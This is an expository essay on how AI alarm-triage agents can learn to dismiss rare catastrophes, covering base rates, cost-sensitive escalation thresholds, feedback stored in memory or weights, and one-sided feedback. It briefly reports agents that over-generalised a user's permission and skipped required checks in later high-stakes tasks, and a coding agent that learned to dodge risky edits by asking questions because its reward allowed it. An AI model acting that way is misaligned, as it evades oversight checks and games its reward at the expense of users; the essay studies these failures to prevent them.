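# Keeping autonomous agents sensitive to rare catastrophes after they learn that most alarms are false

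## How an agent comes to treat an alarm as noise

Alarm triage means deciding which alarms need a person's attention. Control rooms, hospital wards and computer security teams all do it, and most of the alarms they see turn out to be harmless. Some organisations now give part of this work to AI agents, systems that observe, decide and act over many steps with little supervision. An agent can escalate an alarm by passing the case to a human or a higher level of review, or dismiss it by closing the case as harmless, after which nobody looks at it again. The people who receive escalated cases mostly send back benign feedback, meaning reports that the alarm was false or did not matter. An agent that learns from these reports wastes less of their time, but it may also learn to dismiss the rare alarm that signals a catastrophe.

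### One leak in a million readings

Consider an agent that handles gas-leak alarms at a chemical plant. A leak is present in one of every million sensor readings. The sensor raises an alarm for 99% of readings with a leak and 1% of readings without one. Over 100 million readings, the counts are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No leak | 999,999 | 98,999,901 | 99,999,900 |
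| Total | 1,000,098 | 98,999,902 | 100,000,000 |

Of 1,000,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1 in 10,000. Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alarm given a leak into the chance of a leak given an alarm, gives the same answer:

P(leak given alarm) = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Harmless events so outnumber real break-ins that the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on how often the software fires on harmless events. The same is true of the gas sensor. Even if it caught every leak, still only about 1 in 10,000 of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the sensor would have to fire on only one harmless reading in a million.

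The base rate is the share of cases in which the dangerous event is real, before considering the details of any case. It is one in a million at the sensor. The agent sees only the readings that set off an alarm, so its base rate is 1 in 10,000. A miss is a real leak that the agent dismisses, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it escalates. Both terms also apply to the sensor, which acts before the agent. Axelsson used "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, which is 1% here, while the share of alarms that are false is 99.99%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that security researchers still don't clearly understand what a low rate entails.

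"Harmless" also covers two situations. AIChE (2017), the American professional body for chemical engineers, distinguishes unreliable alarms from nuisance alarms, which correctly report a small deviation that needs no response, such as a whiff of gas from a routine sampling valve. Operators may close both kinds with the same click, although only the unreliable alarm points to a faulty sensor.

In signal detection theory, sensitivity is how well a detector distinguishes real events from harmless ones, whatever its threshold. (In medicine, the word means the share of real cases that a test catches.) The threshold is the amount of evidence, or the probability, at which the detector fires or the agent escalates. Suppose the gas sensor's internal signal follows one bell curve in clean air and another, of the same width, during a leak. Engineers who want fewer alarms could raise the threshold until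 the sensor fires on only one in a million harmless readings. Nearly a third of its alarms would then be real, but it would catch only about 46% of leaks. Its sensitivity would not change, because the two curves would be just as far apart. To cut false alarms without missing more leaks, the plant needs a better sensor or further evidence.

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it rates a large group of alarms at 1 in 10,000 each, about one in 10,000 of them should prove real. Calibration gives little protection by itself. When one alarm in 10,000 is real, an agent that assigns that probability to every alarm is calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish real alarms from false ones. High accuracy also gives little protection, because an agent that dismisses every alarm is right 99.99% of the time and still misses every real one.

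### What else changes with the base rate

Operators who call nearly all of these alarms false are right, and so is an agent that comes to agree with them. After one alarm, the agent should put the probability of a leak at 1 in 10,000. The plant's safety depends on whether it still raises that estimate when more evidence arrives. Suppose a second detector, with the same error rates and independent errors, also fires. It fires 99 times as often in a leak as in clean air, so the odds of a leak rise 99-fold and the probability rises to about 1 in 100. A third such detector firing raises it to nearly 1 in 2. An agent that has learned only the base rate will raise its estimate with each alarm, but one that has learned "gas alarms are noise" will dismiss the first alarm and ignore the others.

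Repeated feedback that alarms were false can change more than an agent's estimate of the base rate. The agent may raise its threshold for escalating, although the right threshold also depends on how much harm a miss does compared with an escalation, which a count of false alarms doesn't measure. It may become less sensitive because it stops opening the second detector's log after that check has never found anything. It may also apply a lesson about one corroded sensor to every sensor on the site.

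An agent can also keep discounting an alarm after the conditions that justified doing so have changed. At a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, a rupture disc (a safety membrane that bursts under excess pressure) gave way on a reactor that held methyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas. The disc's alarm worked, but it had a history of signalling bursts when the disc was intact, and according to AIChE the operators did not know that the plant had since upgraded the device. The US Chemical Safety Board (2011) found that they had come to see the alarm as a nuisance they could safely ignore. About 2,000 pounds of gas had escaped by the time an air monitor alerted staff, five days after production began. The operators' view of the alarm may have suited the old device, but nobody had given them a reason to revise it. Sociologists use the term "normalization of deviance" for the wider pattern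 in which people grow used to a warning sign because no harm has followed it.

### Where the feedback lodges

When an agent built on a language model is told that an alarm was false, that feedback can persist in the current context, in a written memory or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) represents all three in one expression. The agent samples its next action from a policy π<sub>θ+Δ</sub>(action given q, h, m), where q is the task, h the working context, m the written memory, θ the original weights and Δ the changes that experience has made to them. A run of "false alarm" replies can change the agent's behavior through h, m or Δ, and which one it is determines how long the effect lasts and who can find it.

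The agent's context holds today's alarms and the operator's answers to them. Twenty replies of "false" may sway the twenty-first decision, but their influence ends when the session closes or the system cuts the text short. A stored memory survives into later sessions, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists as an advantage that the agent can inspect and edit what it has learned. However, memories are often summaries, and Ren and colleagues observe that later reasoning cannot recover a detail that a summary left out. For example, the agent may store "Sensor B, 9:40, false, contractors welding nearby" as "Sensor B alarms are false", which omits the welding. A model that misreads the feedback will also store a misleading lesson, a weakness that *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) attributes to this family of methods.

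In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) observed the widening directly. During small coding chores, such as deleting a stale file, a user told the agent that it need not keep asking for confirmation. Across five models, 69 to 94% of the notes the agents then wrote stated a standing rule. The researchers next gave fresh sessions simulated high-stakes tasks. With no memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a required check in under 1% of episodes. They did so in 10 to 60% of episodes with the raw transcript of the chore in context, and in 35 to 81% with their own notes. How broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often the agent misbehaved, so reading the notes would not reliably have exposed the danger. The team tested mostly one model family, on scenarios designed to provoke the failure, and permission to skip a question differs from a report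 that an alarm was false. The experiment therefore shows one way a harmless lesson can spread, but not how often this would happen in an agent that handles alarms.

Retraining stores the lesson in the model's weights, so there is no written note to inspect. This can happen quickly. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a code editor feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions users accept. The company deploys a new version and collects the data for the next training step within two hours. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25 and making no suggestion scores 0, so the model does best by suggesting an edit only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

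That is an improvement for code completion. But suppose the gas-leak agent were trained with the same reward, with a confirmed leak in place of an accepted suggestion. A lone alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a real leak, so escalating it would have an expected reward of almost exactly −0.25, while dismissing it would have a reward of zero. Training would teach the agent to dismiss every lone alarm, even if every operator report were accurate.

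Training can also move a lesson from an external record into the model itself. *ENGRAM* (2026) is a method for deciding when stored experience should enter training and when the system can remove the external record. Before removal, it compares the updated model without the record to the original model with it. If a plant used such a method and later found that a lesson about sensor B was wrong, deleting the note would no longer be enough, and the engineers might have to retrain the model.

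### "That alarm was false" and "stop sending me these"

An operator at the end of a long shift might tell an agent that monitors for gas leaks either "That alarm was false" or "Stop sending me these," and the agent should respond to each differently. The first is evidence about how often alarms are real, and it should usually change the agent's estimate very little. For example, if 1 of the last 10,000 alarms was real, another false one makes it 1 in 10,001. The second is an instruction. It can take the agent from escalating every such alarm to escalating none, but it is not evidence about whether gas is leaking. An agent that confuses the two will think leaks are less likely because an operator was busy, or stop escalating alarms after one false reading.

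Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, formalised a closely related distinction. In their model, a knowledgeable speaker helps a listener choose among mushrooms of different value. An instruction names a mushroom to pick. The model treats it as a partial policy, which fixes the action in some situations and leaves it open in others. A description gives the value of a feature, for example that blue is worth −2. In simulations, instructions earned the listener more when it would make only one or two choices under close supervision, but descriptions earned more as it made more choices alone, because they carried over to patches of mushrooms the speaker had not seen.

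The parallel is loose because these descriptions concern what is valuable, while an alarm report concerns what happened. The result about generalisation is still relevant to the plant. An agent that runs for months will meet alarms the operator didn't have in mind when typing "these", such as one that coincides with a drop in line pressure. Sumers and colleagues also define a pragmatic listener, which infers the values that would make an utterance sensible. Such a listener would infer that the operator wants fewer pointless interruptions but still wants to hear about a leak.

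At least one commercial product separates these messages. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent sorts alerts about phishing and other attacks. According to its documentation, an analyst who corrects a verdict can save the reason for audit only, or can teach the agent by previewing the "lesson" it derives from the comment and storing that lesson in its memory. The agent then uses the lesson as supporting evidence on similar alerts. Teaching works only for email and collaboration alerts so far. Alert-tuning rules, a separate tool, come closer to "stop sending me these". They resolve chosen alerts automatically, and the agent does not triage those alerts. Microsoft tells analysts to avoid "vague or universal statements" in feedback, and one of its examples of bad feedback would have the agent treat any email with a cheerful subject line as legitimate.

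### Missing the leak and flooding the operator

The agent can fail by dismissing a real leak or by escalating more alarms than the operator can handle. Suppose the plant takes 10,000 readings a day. An agent that escalates every alarm sends the operator about 100 cases a day, and a real leak occurs roughly once every 100 days. At five minutes a case, checking them takes more than eight hours a day.

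A flood of false alarms leads people to miss real ones, because they stop checking. Axelsson imagined a small office network with two intrusions a day and a single security officer. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of the alarms are real. Axelsson thought such a low share would "teach" the officer to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. Axelsson based this conjecture on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

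Language models already dismiss real alarms. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model decided which security alerts an analyst should see. It closed about 90% of the false ones, cutting them from 32.7 a day to around 3. It also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts for which it had seen evidence of an attack. The model dismissed these attacks even though more than half of the alerts in that test were real, a base rate thousands of times higher than the gas plant's.

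Training on user feedback can also push an agent towards asking too many questions. The code editor company Cursor reported in March 2026 that its coding agent Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised the agent for code it did not write. If this had continued, the agent would have made far fewer edits. The engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

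Repairing a faulty alarm reduces the need to raise the threshold for responding to it. *HSE's Leak / gas detection*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, includes procedures to confirm that a release has occurred, investigate false alarms and change the system so that operators keep their confidence in it. A report that sensor B fired in clean air can go to the maintenance crew as well as to the agent. After the repair, someone has to tell the agent that the sensor now works, or the agent will keep discounting the alarm as the DuPont operators did.

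## Decision theory: when a probable false alarm should still be escalated

An agent can be right to act on a possibility that it considers very unlikely. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. The bank would lose much more by paying a thief than by annoying an honest customer. The gas plant's agent can use decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, to turn this reasoning into a threshold for escalating an alarm.

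### The threshold

Let p be the agent's probability that an alarm is real, given everything it knows about the case. Let C be the cost of an escalation and L the cost of a miss. Escalating costs C whether or not gas is leaking. Dismissing costs nothing if the alarm is false and L if it is real, so over many such alarms it costs p × L on average. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

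An agent should escalate an alarm when the probability that it is real exceeds C / L, where C is the cost of escalating and L is the cost of missing a real leak. Suppose an escalation takes $20 of the operator's time and a missed leak costs $5 million. The cost ratio, L / C, is then 250,000, and the threshold is 4 in a million. A lone gas alarm is real 1 time in 10,000, which is 25 times the threshold. Dismissing it costs $500 on average, while escalating it costs $20. The agent should therefore escalate every lone alarm, although nearly all of them will be false. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states the same rule in terms of confidence. With these figures, the agent should dismiss an alarm only if it is at least 99.9996% sure that the alarm is false.

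The derivation assumes that escalation averts the loss, but the operator may overlook the leak, or the gas may ignite before anyone reaches the valve. If escalation averts the loss in a share s of real cases, the threshold rises to C / (s × L). With s at one half, it is 8 in a million. A lone alarm would still be worth escalating as long as operators averted more than 4% of the losses. Olaya, Verbeke and colleagues (2021), in *To do or not to do*, treat the same issue in marketing, where a discount is worth offering only to customers who would buy with it but not without it.

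A reviewer can also make matters worse by raising a false alarm. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, account for this in their version of the rule. Their model predicts which days the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon, and a policy decides which predictions an expert should review. The penalty is 1 for a review, 3 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed warm day. When the simulated expert was right only 70% of the time, a policy that allowed for the expert's errors sent 36.8% of days for review, compared with 44.0% for one that did not, and the average daily penalty fell from 1.99 to 1.56.

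### Four costs instead of two

Elkan gives the general rule, which assigns a separate cost to each combination of decision and outcome. The costs for the gas plant are as follows.

| | Alarm is false | Alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | c₀₀ = $0 | c₀₁ = $5,000,000 |
| Escalate | c₁₀ = $20 | c₁₁ = $20 |

The agent should escalate when p is above

p* = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁).

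An unnecessary escalation wastes c₁₀ − c₀₀, and a necessary one saves c₀₁ − c₁₁. With the figures in the table, p* is again 4 in a million. If a leak does $1 million of damage before the operator can act, c₁₁ becomes $1,000,020 and the threshold rises to 5 in a million.

The formula requires both differences to be positive, which Elkan calls the "reasonableness" conditions. If a leak cost as much after an escalation as after a dismissal, the agent should never escalate. All four entries also have to use the same baseline. The entry for a real alarm that the agent escalated must therefore include the $20 cost of the operator's time, even though escalating was the correct decision. Entering zero instead would barely change the threshold at the plant, but the error matters more where the costs are closer together, as in the bank-loan dataset that Elkan uses to illustrate it.

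### What benign feedback should change

Now suppose an alarm goes off while contractors are welding nearby, and the agent knows from past cases that this pattern is 100 times more likely with a false alarm than with a leak. The probability of a leak falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million, which is below the threshold. Dismissing the alarm costs $5 on average and escalating it costs $20, so the agent should dismiss it. The agent can learn such a pattern from operators' reports of false alarms.

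Such feedback should change p but not L. At the old probability, dismissing a lone alarm would be right only if a miss cost less than $200,000, and false alarms are not evidence that it does. Elkan advises training the classifier on the data as they are, having it estimate probabilities, and then applying the costs in an explicit calculation. This keeps p and L separate, so the probabilities can follow a change in the base rate. If better maintenance made real alarms ten times rarer, a lone alarm would be real about 10 times in a million, and the agent should still escalate it.

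An operator's "Stop sending me these" may be evidence that C, the cost of an interruption, is higher than the agent assumed. If the operator's attention is worth $200 per case today, the threshold rises tenfold to 40 in a million, which a lone alarm still exceeds. The agent should dismiss lone alarms on cost grounds only if an interruption costs more than $500.

### The same rule in signal detection theory

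Signal detection theory states the rule in terms of a likelihood ratio: how many times likelier the evidence is if the event is real than if it is not. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the ratio at which an ideal observer should respond. In the notation used here, the agent should escalate when

P(evidence given leak) / P(evidence given no leak) > [P(no leak) / P(leak)] × [(c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₀₁ − c₁₁)].

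The first factor on the right is the odds against a leak before the evidence arrives, and the second comes from the costs. After a gas alarm, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 against a leak and the cost factor is 0.000004, which gives a product of 0.04. The agent should therefore escalate unless the remaining evidence is more than 25 times likelier with a false alarm than with a leak. The welding pattern exceeds that threshold, so the agent need not escalate, but it should still escalate if the pattern is only 10 times likelier with a false alarm.

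The rarity of an event raises the threshold for an alarm, and the harm from missing it lowers the threshold. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening, where the rarity of bombs is a reason to demand strong evidence and the harm from missing one is a reason to act on weak evidence. For the gas sensor itself, with one leak in a million readings, the two factors nearly cancel. A million multiplied by 0.000004 is 4, so the sensor should fire when its signal is at least four times as likely in a leak as in clean air.

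With the bell curves described earlier, and an operator who receives every alarm, this would mean raising the sensor's threshold slightly. The sensor would then fire on 0.43% of harmless readings instead of 1%, and catch 98% of leaks instead of 99%. Misses and escalations together would cost about $193,000 per million readings, down from $250,000. The far higher threshold considered earlier, at which the sensor misses more than half of all leaks, would raise the cost to about $2.7 million.

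### Why a 50% threshold fails

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) point out in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* that a threshold is optimal only for a particular goal. If the goal is to be right as often as possible, costs don't affect the threshold, and the agent should escalate only when p exceeds 50%. That threshold would also minimise cost if a miss were exactly twice as expensive as an escalation, so an agent that uses it at the plant is treating a $5 million leak as a $40 loss. The 25% threshold from the code editor's reward, discussed earlier, would amount to treating the leak as an $80 loss.

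The error persists even when the evidence is strong. After three independent detectors have fired, the probability of a leak is just under one half. An agent rewarded for accuracy would dismiss the case, at an expected cost of nearly $2.5 million.

Training for accuracy can produce this behaviour without anyone choosing a threshold. Elkan describes a standard method for simplifying decision trees that, when one class is rare, often reduces the tree to a single node that assigns every case to the common class. Accuracy is also a popular metric. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to catalogue the metrics in 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, accuracy had a share of more than 50%. They note that in prostate cancer screening, a 50% threshold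 would imply that death is exactly twice as bad as a side effect of treatment.

The correct threshold is harder to apply because it needs calibrated probabilities. Olaya and colleagues note that a score that only ranks cases is not enough. An agent that rates every gas alarm as "under 1%" may be right each time, but it cannot tell whether the probability is 100 in a million, which calls for escalation, or 1 in a million, which does not.

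### When the operator can take only a few cases

The plant's sensor raises about 100 alarms a day. If the operator can investigate only 20, the agent has to rank them. Yu and colleagues prove that the cheapest policy escalates the cases with the largest expected saving, and stops early if no remaining case is worth its review. With a reliable operator, the saving is p × L − C. The gas alarm, with an expected loss of $500, should therefore go ahead of a pump alarm with a 1 in 100 chance of signalling a $10,000 repair, which has an expected loss of $100. Ranking by probability alone would reverse that order, because the pump alarm is 100 times more likely to be real.

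The limit also changes what an escalation costs, because adding a case to a full list means dropping another. If the last case on the list has an expected loss of $500, a new case must exceed that to replace it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models that pass cases to busy experts, therefore lets the cost of deferring vary with the experts' current load. However, the alarms left off the list are no safer than before. Closing 80 gas alarms a day for lack of time gives up $38,400 in expected daily savings, far more than another operator would cost.

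Cases may also differ in how long they take to review and in whether the reviewer can do anything about them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then divides by the cost of the review. If cases take unequal time, sorting by this score is only a shortcut, because finding the best set is a knapsack problem, like choosing which items of different value and weight to fit into one bag.

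A test of the idea used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review a fifth. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value caught almost the same number of wrong answers, but about 102 of those caught by review value were repairable, compared with 43 of those caught by risk. Ranking by review value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because they were harder to repair in this benchmark. That would be a bad tradeoff for an agent guarding against catastrophes. Its ranking score should give credit for any action that limits the harm, such as evacuating a building when nobody can repair a leak.

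### A cheap check before escalating

The agent can often investigate an alarm before it interrupts anyone. The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves when the agent learns something before it decides. A check has value only if at least one possible result would change the decision, and it is worth making if that value outweighs the drawbacks of checking.

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, order a test or do neither. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat; above the upper one, treat without testing; and between them, test and act on the result. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives formulas that carry over to the plant. Let F be the cost of an unnecessary escalation, B the saving from a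 necessary one and K the cost of the check. The check detects a share d of leaks and correctly clears a share q of harmless cases.

Lower threshold = [(1 − q)F + K] / [(1 − q)F + dB]

Upper threshold = [qF − K] / [qF + (1 − d)B]

Suppose that reading the second gas detector's log costs $1 and that the detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a leak. The lower threshold is then 0.24 in a million and the upper one is 376 in a million. After a lone alarm, the probability of a leak is 100 in a million, which lies between the two thresholds, so the agent should read the log first. If the second detector stayed silent, the probability falls to about 1 in a million and the agent can dismiss the alarm. If it fired, the probability rises to about 1 in 100 and the agent should escalate.

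This policy costs $6.20 per alarm on average: $1 for the check, 20 cents for escalations and $5 for the leaks that the second detector misses. It also reduces escalations from about 100 a day to one, compared with escalating every alarm, which costs $20 per alarm. If the agent stopped reading the log because it so rarely found a leak there, the average cost would rise to $20 per alarm if it escalated everything and $500 if it dismissed everything.

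The figures depend on the two detectors making independent errors. Böttcher and Felder make the same assumption and acknowledge that test results may be correlated in practice. If one power fault can silence the second detector during a leak, its silence is weaker evidence against a leak than the calculation assumes.

Language models can apply the principle to questions for a user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had models estimate how likely each possible state of the world was, simulate the answers to a candidate question, and ask it only if the expected gain outweighed the burden on the user. They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the stakes in the guessing and diagnosis tasks differed only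 by a factor of ten, and the method relies on probabilities that the model states itself, so these results are little evidence that a model could handle a cost ratio of 250,000. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether agents ask the right questions. Its benchmark hides facts from the agent and uses an optimisation program to calculate how much worse the agent's plan could be without each one. It also hides facts that make no difference to the plan, so an agent gains nothing by asking about everything.

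### Huge losses at tiny probabilities

If the threshold is C / L, a large enough L seems to justify escalating everything. Suppose someone at the plant argues that a leak could destroy the neighbouring town, at a cost of $50 billion. The threshold then falls to 0.4 in a billion. Even a reading that sets off no alarm has about a 10 in a billion chance of hiding a leak, so the agent would have to escalate all 10,000 readings a day. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence gets someone's wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

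One reply is that real losses are bounded, since the plant holds a limited amount of gas. L should be the average loss from a missed leak, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If one missed leak in 10,000 would destroy the town, that adds $5 million to the average. L doubles to $10 million and the threshold falls to 2 in a million, but the chance of a leak behind a silent reading is still far below that. This reply is weaker when the average loss is enormous, but even then the plant would do better to install more detectors than to have an operator investigate 10,000 readings a day.

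The cost of operator attention is a stronger answer, because it grows with the stakes. Each extra case leaves the operator less time and patience for the others, one of which may be real. Suppose that an additional escalation makes the operator 0.1 percentage points less likely to catch a real leak elsewhere in the day's queue, and that such a leak is present on one day in 100. The escalation then costs C + 0.01 × 0.001 × L, and the threshold becomes

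C / L + 0.00001.

With L at $5 million, the threshold is 14 in a million. Raising L shrinks only the first term, so the threshold never falls below 10 in a million, however large the loss. The agent still closes silent readings and sends lone alarms to the operator. The 0.1-point figure is an illustration, and a plant would have to measure how much false alarms weaken later responses.

The agent can also demand evidence specific to the case. A story about how gas might be escaping unnoticed fits every reading equally well, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the probability. An agent that rates a leak as more likely because a leak would be terrible counts the harm twice, once in the probability and again in the decision to escalate. But the alarm is itself specific evidence, because it is 99 times more likely during a leak than without one, and an agent that always demanded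 more would dismiss the lone alarms that it should escalate.

Unfamiliar cases are harder because the agent may have no reliable likelihood ratio for them. Yu and colleagues tested a system that assumed at least a 50% chance that the model was wrong whenever the readings looked unlike the training data. When they moved it to ten new river stations, it classed every day at all ten as unfamiliar and sent them all for review. With a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews, this policy had the lowest loss at eight stations. When the researchers fixed the share of cases for review and capped the reviewer's accuracy at 90%, the system never beat the best alternative. Escalating everything unfamiliar is therefore a reasonable temporary measure if reviewers have the capacity, but it does not help them find the dangerous cases.

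### When the cost of a miss is uncertain

The cost of a leak is uncertain, but many decisions don't depend on its exact value. If estimates of L range from $1 million to $25 million, the threshold for escalation is between 0.8 and 20 in a million. A lone alarm, with a 100 in a million chance of a leak, should be escalated at any of these values. The alarm during welding, with a 1 in a million chance, should be dismissed unless a missed leak costs more than $20 million. Better cost estimates, like the second detector's log, are worth getting only when they could change a decision.

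Where the estimate does matter, the agent should average the possible costs of a miss before calculating the threshold. If a miss is equally likely to cost $1 million or $25 million, the average is $13 million and the threshold is 1.5 in a million. Averaging the two thresholds instead gives 10.4 in a million, nearly seven times too high. If a single large loss would bankrupt an organisation, the organisation should also set L higher than the dollar loss.

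An evaluation can also cover a range of cost ratios. Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. It equals the average cost of using the model's predictions when the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. That range is far too wide for rare catastrophes, because thresholds below 1 in 1,000 make up only a thousandth of it. Flores and colleagues also describe scores restricted to a plausible range, which might run from 0.8 to 20 in a million for the gas plant.

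At thresholds this low, the probability may be harder to estimate than the cost. In the salmon study, the threshold for reviewing a day that the model predicted to be safe was 1 in 100, which is 2,500 times the gas plant's threshold. Even so, Yu and colleagues, who had 1,195 days of data to train their estimate of the model's errors, concluded that they needed a longer record to estimate such low risks accurately.

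## Learning theory: what a record of false alarms can and cannot show

At the plant, where 1 gas alarm in 10,000 is real, there is a 90% chance that an agent's first 1,000 alarms will all be false. An agent with that record might wrongly conclude that alarms are never real. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from experience, helps to explain how little such a record proves and what the agent can do about it.

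### Events that have not happened yet

After n false alarms and no real one, the share of alarms that are real is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a share p of alarms is real and the alarms are independent, the chance of n false ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

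After 1,000 harmless alarms, the bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million, which is 750 times the plant's escalation threshold of 4 in a million. The bound would fall to the threshold only after about 750,000 harmless alarms in a row, which would take more than 20 years at 100 alarms a day. This plant would almost certainly never produce such a record, because about 75 in every 750,000 of its alarms are real.

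The bound shows which rates the record makes implausible, but the decision to escalate depends on the agent's best estimate of the rate. A Bayesian agent combines the record with a prior, its belief before the first alarm. The prior can take the form of a count of imaginary alarms, some true and some false. If the agent starts with *w* imaginary alarms, of which *a* are true, its estimate after *n* false alarms is *a* / (*w* + *n*). Laplace's rule of succession starts with one true alarm and one false one. The table compares it with other priors.

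| Imaginary alarms at the start | Estimate at the start | Estimate after 1,000 harmless alarms | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 real in 2 (Laplace) | 500,000 in a million | 998 in a million | Escalate |
| 1 real in 10,000 | 100 in a million | 91 in a million | Escalate |
| 0.01 real in 100 | 100 in a million | 9 in a million | Escalate |
| 0.001 real in 10 | 100 in a million | 1 in a million | Dismiss |
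| 0 real in any number | 0 | 0 | Dismiss |

Three of these agents start with the same estimate and see the same alarms, yet one dismisses the next alarm and the other two escalate it. The agent with 10,000 imaginary alarms is confident that the true share is close to 1 in 10,000, perhaps because it has leak records from similar plants. The agent with only 10 imaginary alarms believes that these alarms probably never signal a leak, but that there is a small chance they often do. A thousand harmless alarms nearly rule out that chance, so its estimate falls sharply. We cannot tell from the alarm record which agent is right, so choosing a prior requires other evidence, such as sensor tests.

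A prior of zero is worse than a low one. When a second detector fires, the agent should multiply the odds of a leak by 99, but if the prior is zero, the odds stay at zero. An agent that used the raw frequency, 0 out of 1,000, as its prior would have the same problem.

### Why an agent that dismisses alarms stops learning

These calculations assume that somebody checked all 1,000 alarms. In practice, the operator reports only on the alarms that the agent escalates. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies this kind of one-sided feedback. The name comes from a toy example, described in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), in which a learner at a packaging plant looks at apples one at a time and decides whether to taste each one. The learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For the gas agent, escalating an alarm corresponds to tasting an apple.

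One-sided feedback can correct an agent's overestimate of a risk but leave an underestimate in place. Suppose the agent believes that 1,000 in a million alarms of some kind are real, when the true figure is 1 in a million. It escalates them, learns that they are harmless and lowers its estimate. If it instead believes that the figure is 2 in a million when the true figure is 100 in a million, it dismisses them all, gets no feedback and keeps its estimate. If it also counts each dismissed alarm as a confirmed harmless one, its estimate falls further without any new evidence. A large leak would eventually lead the agent to correct its estimate, but the alarm was there to prevent that accident.

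*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows how many more mistakes an agent can make when this feedback is missing. Suppose exactly one of many kinds of alarm signals a leak, and the agent does not know which. If it learned the truth about every alarm, it could dismiss them all until the first leak and escalate that kind from then on, making one mistake. If it learned the truth only about the alarms it escalated, the same strategy would lead it to dismiss the dangerous kind forever.

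The remedy in Long and colleagues' work is to escalate some alarms at random. Suppose that, with full feedback, a learner makes at most M₊ unnecessary escalations and M₋ misses. With one-sided feedback over T alarms, a randomised version of it makes on average at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes. In the example, M₊ is 0 and M₋ is 1, so the limit is 200 mistakes over 10,000 alarms. Raman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid mistakes that grow with the square root of T on this problem.

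The square root comes from a tradeoff between wasted escalations and missed dangers. If the agent escalates a random share q of the alarms it would otherwise dismiss, it wastes about qT escalations over T alarms. It also misses a dangerous kind of alarm about 1/q times before a random escalation reveals the danger. The sum of wasted escalations and misses is smallest when q is 1/√T. Over 10,000 alarms, that is 1%, which gives about 100 wasted escalations and 100 misses.

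The formula gives equal weight to a miss and a wasted escalation, but a hundred missed leaks would be intolerable at a gas plant. If a miss is 250,000 times as bad as a wasted escalation, as at this plant, the best share of alarms to escalate becomes √(250,000 / T), which is above 100% for any T below 250,000. In this worst case, an agent should therefore escalate all of its first 250,000 alarms. Frequent requests for feedback are a practical problem even at ordinary stakes. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), which considers tasks such as spam filtering, reports that the apple-tasting method may ask for many labels.

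Gangrade, Kag and colleagues use a model closer to alarm triage in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*. Their learner receives feedback only when it declines to classify a case, for example to call on more resources. Some cases may stay ambiguous no matter how much the learner sees, so it can be right to keep declining them. A lone gas alarm is such a case for an agent with no second detector to consult.

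### Random audits of dismissed alarms

Random checks can also measure how many leaks the agent misses. Suppose agents have dismissed a million alarms across a company's many plants of this kind. Auditors check a random half of the dismissed alarms that coincided with a drop in line pressure and a random 5% of the rest.

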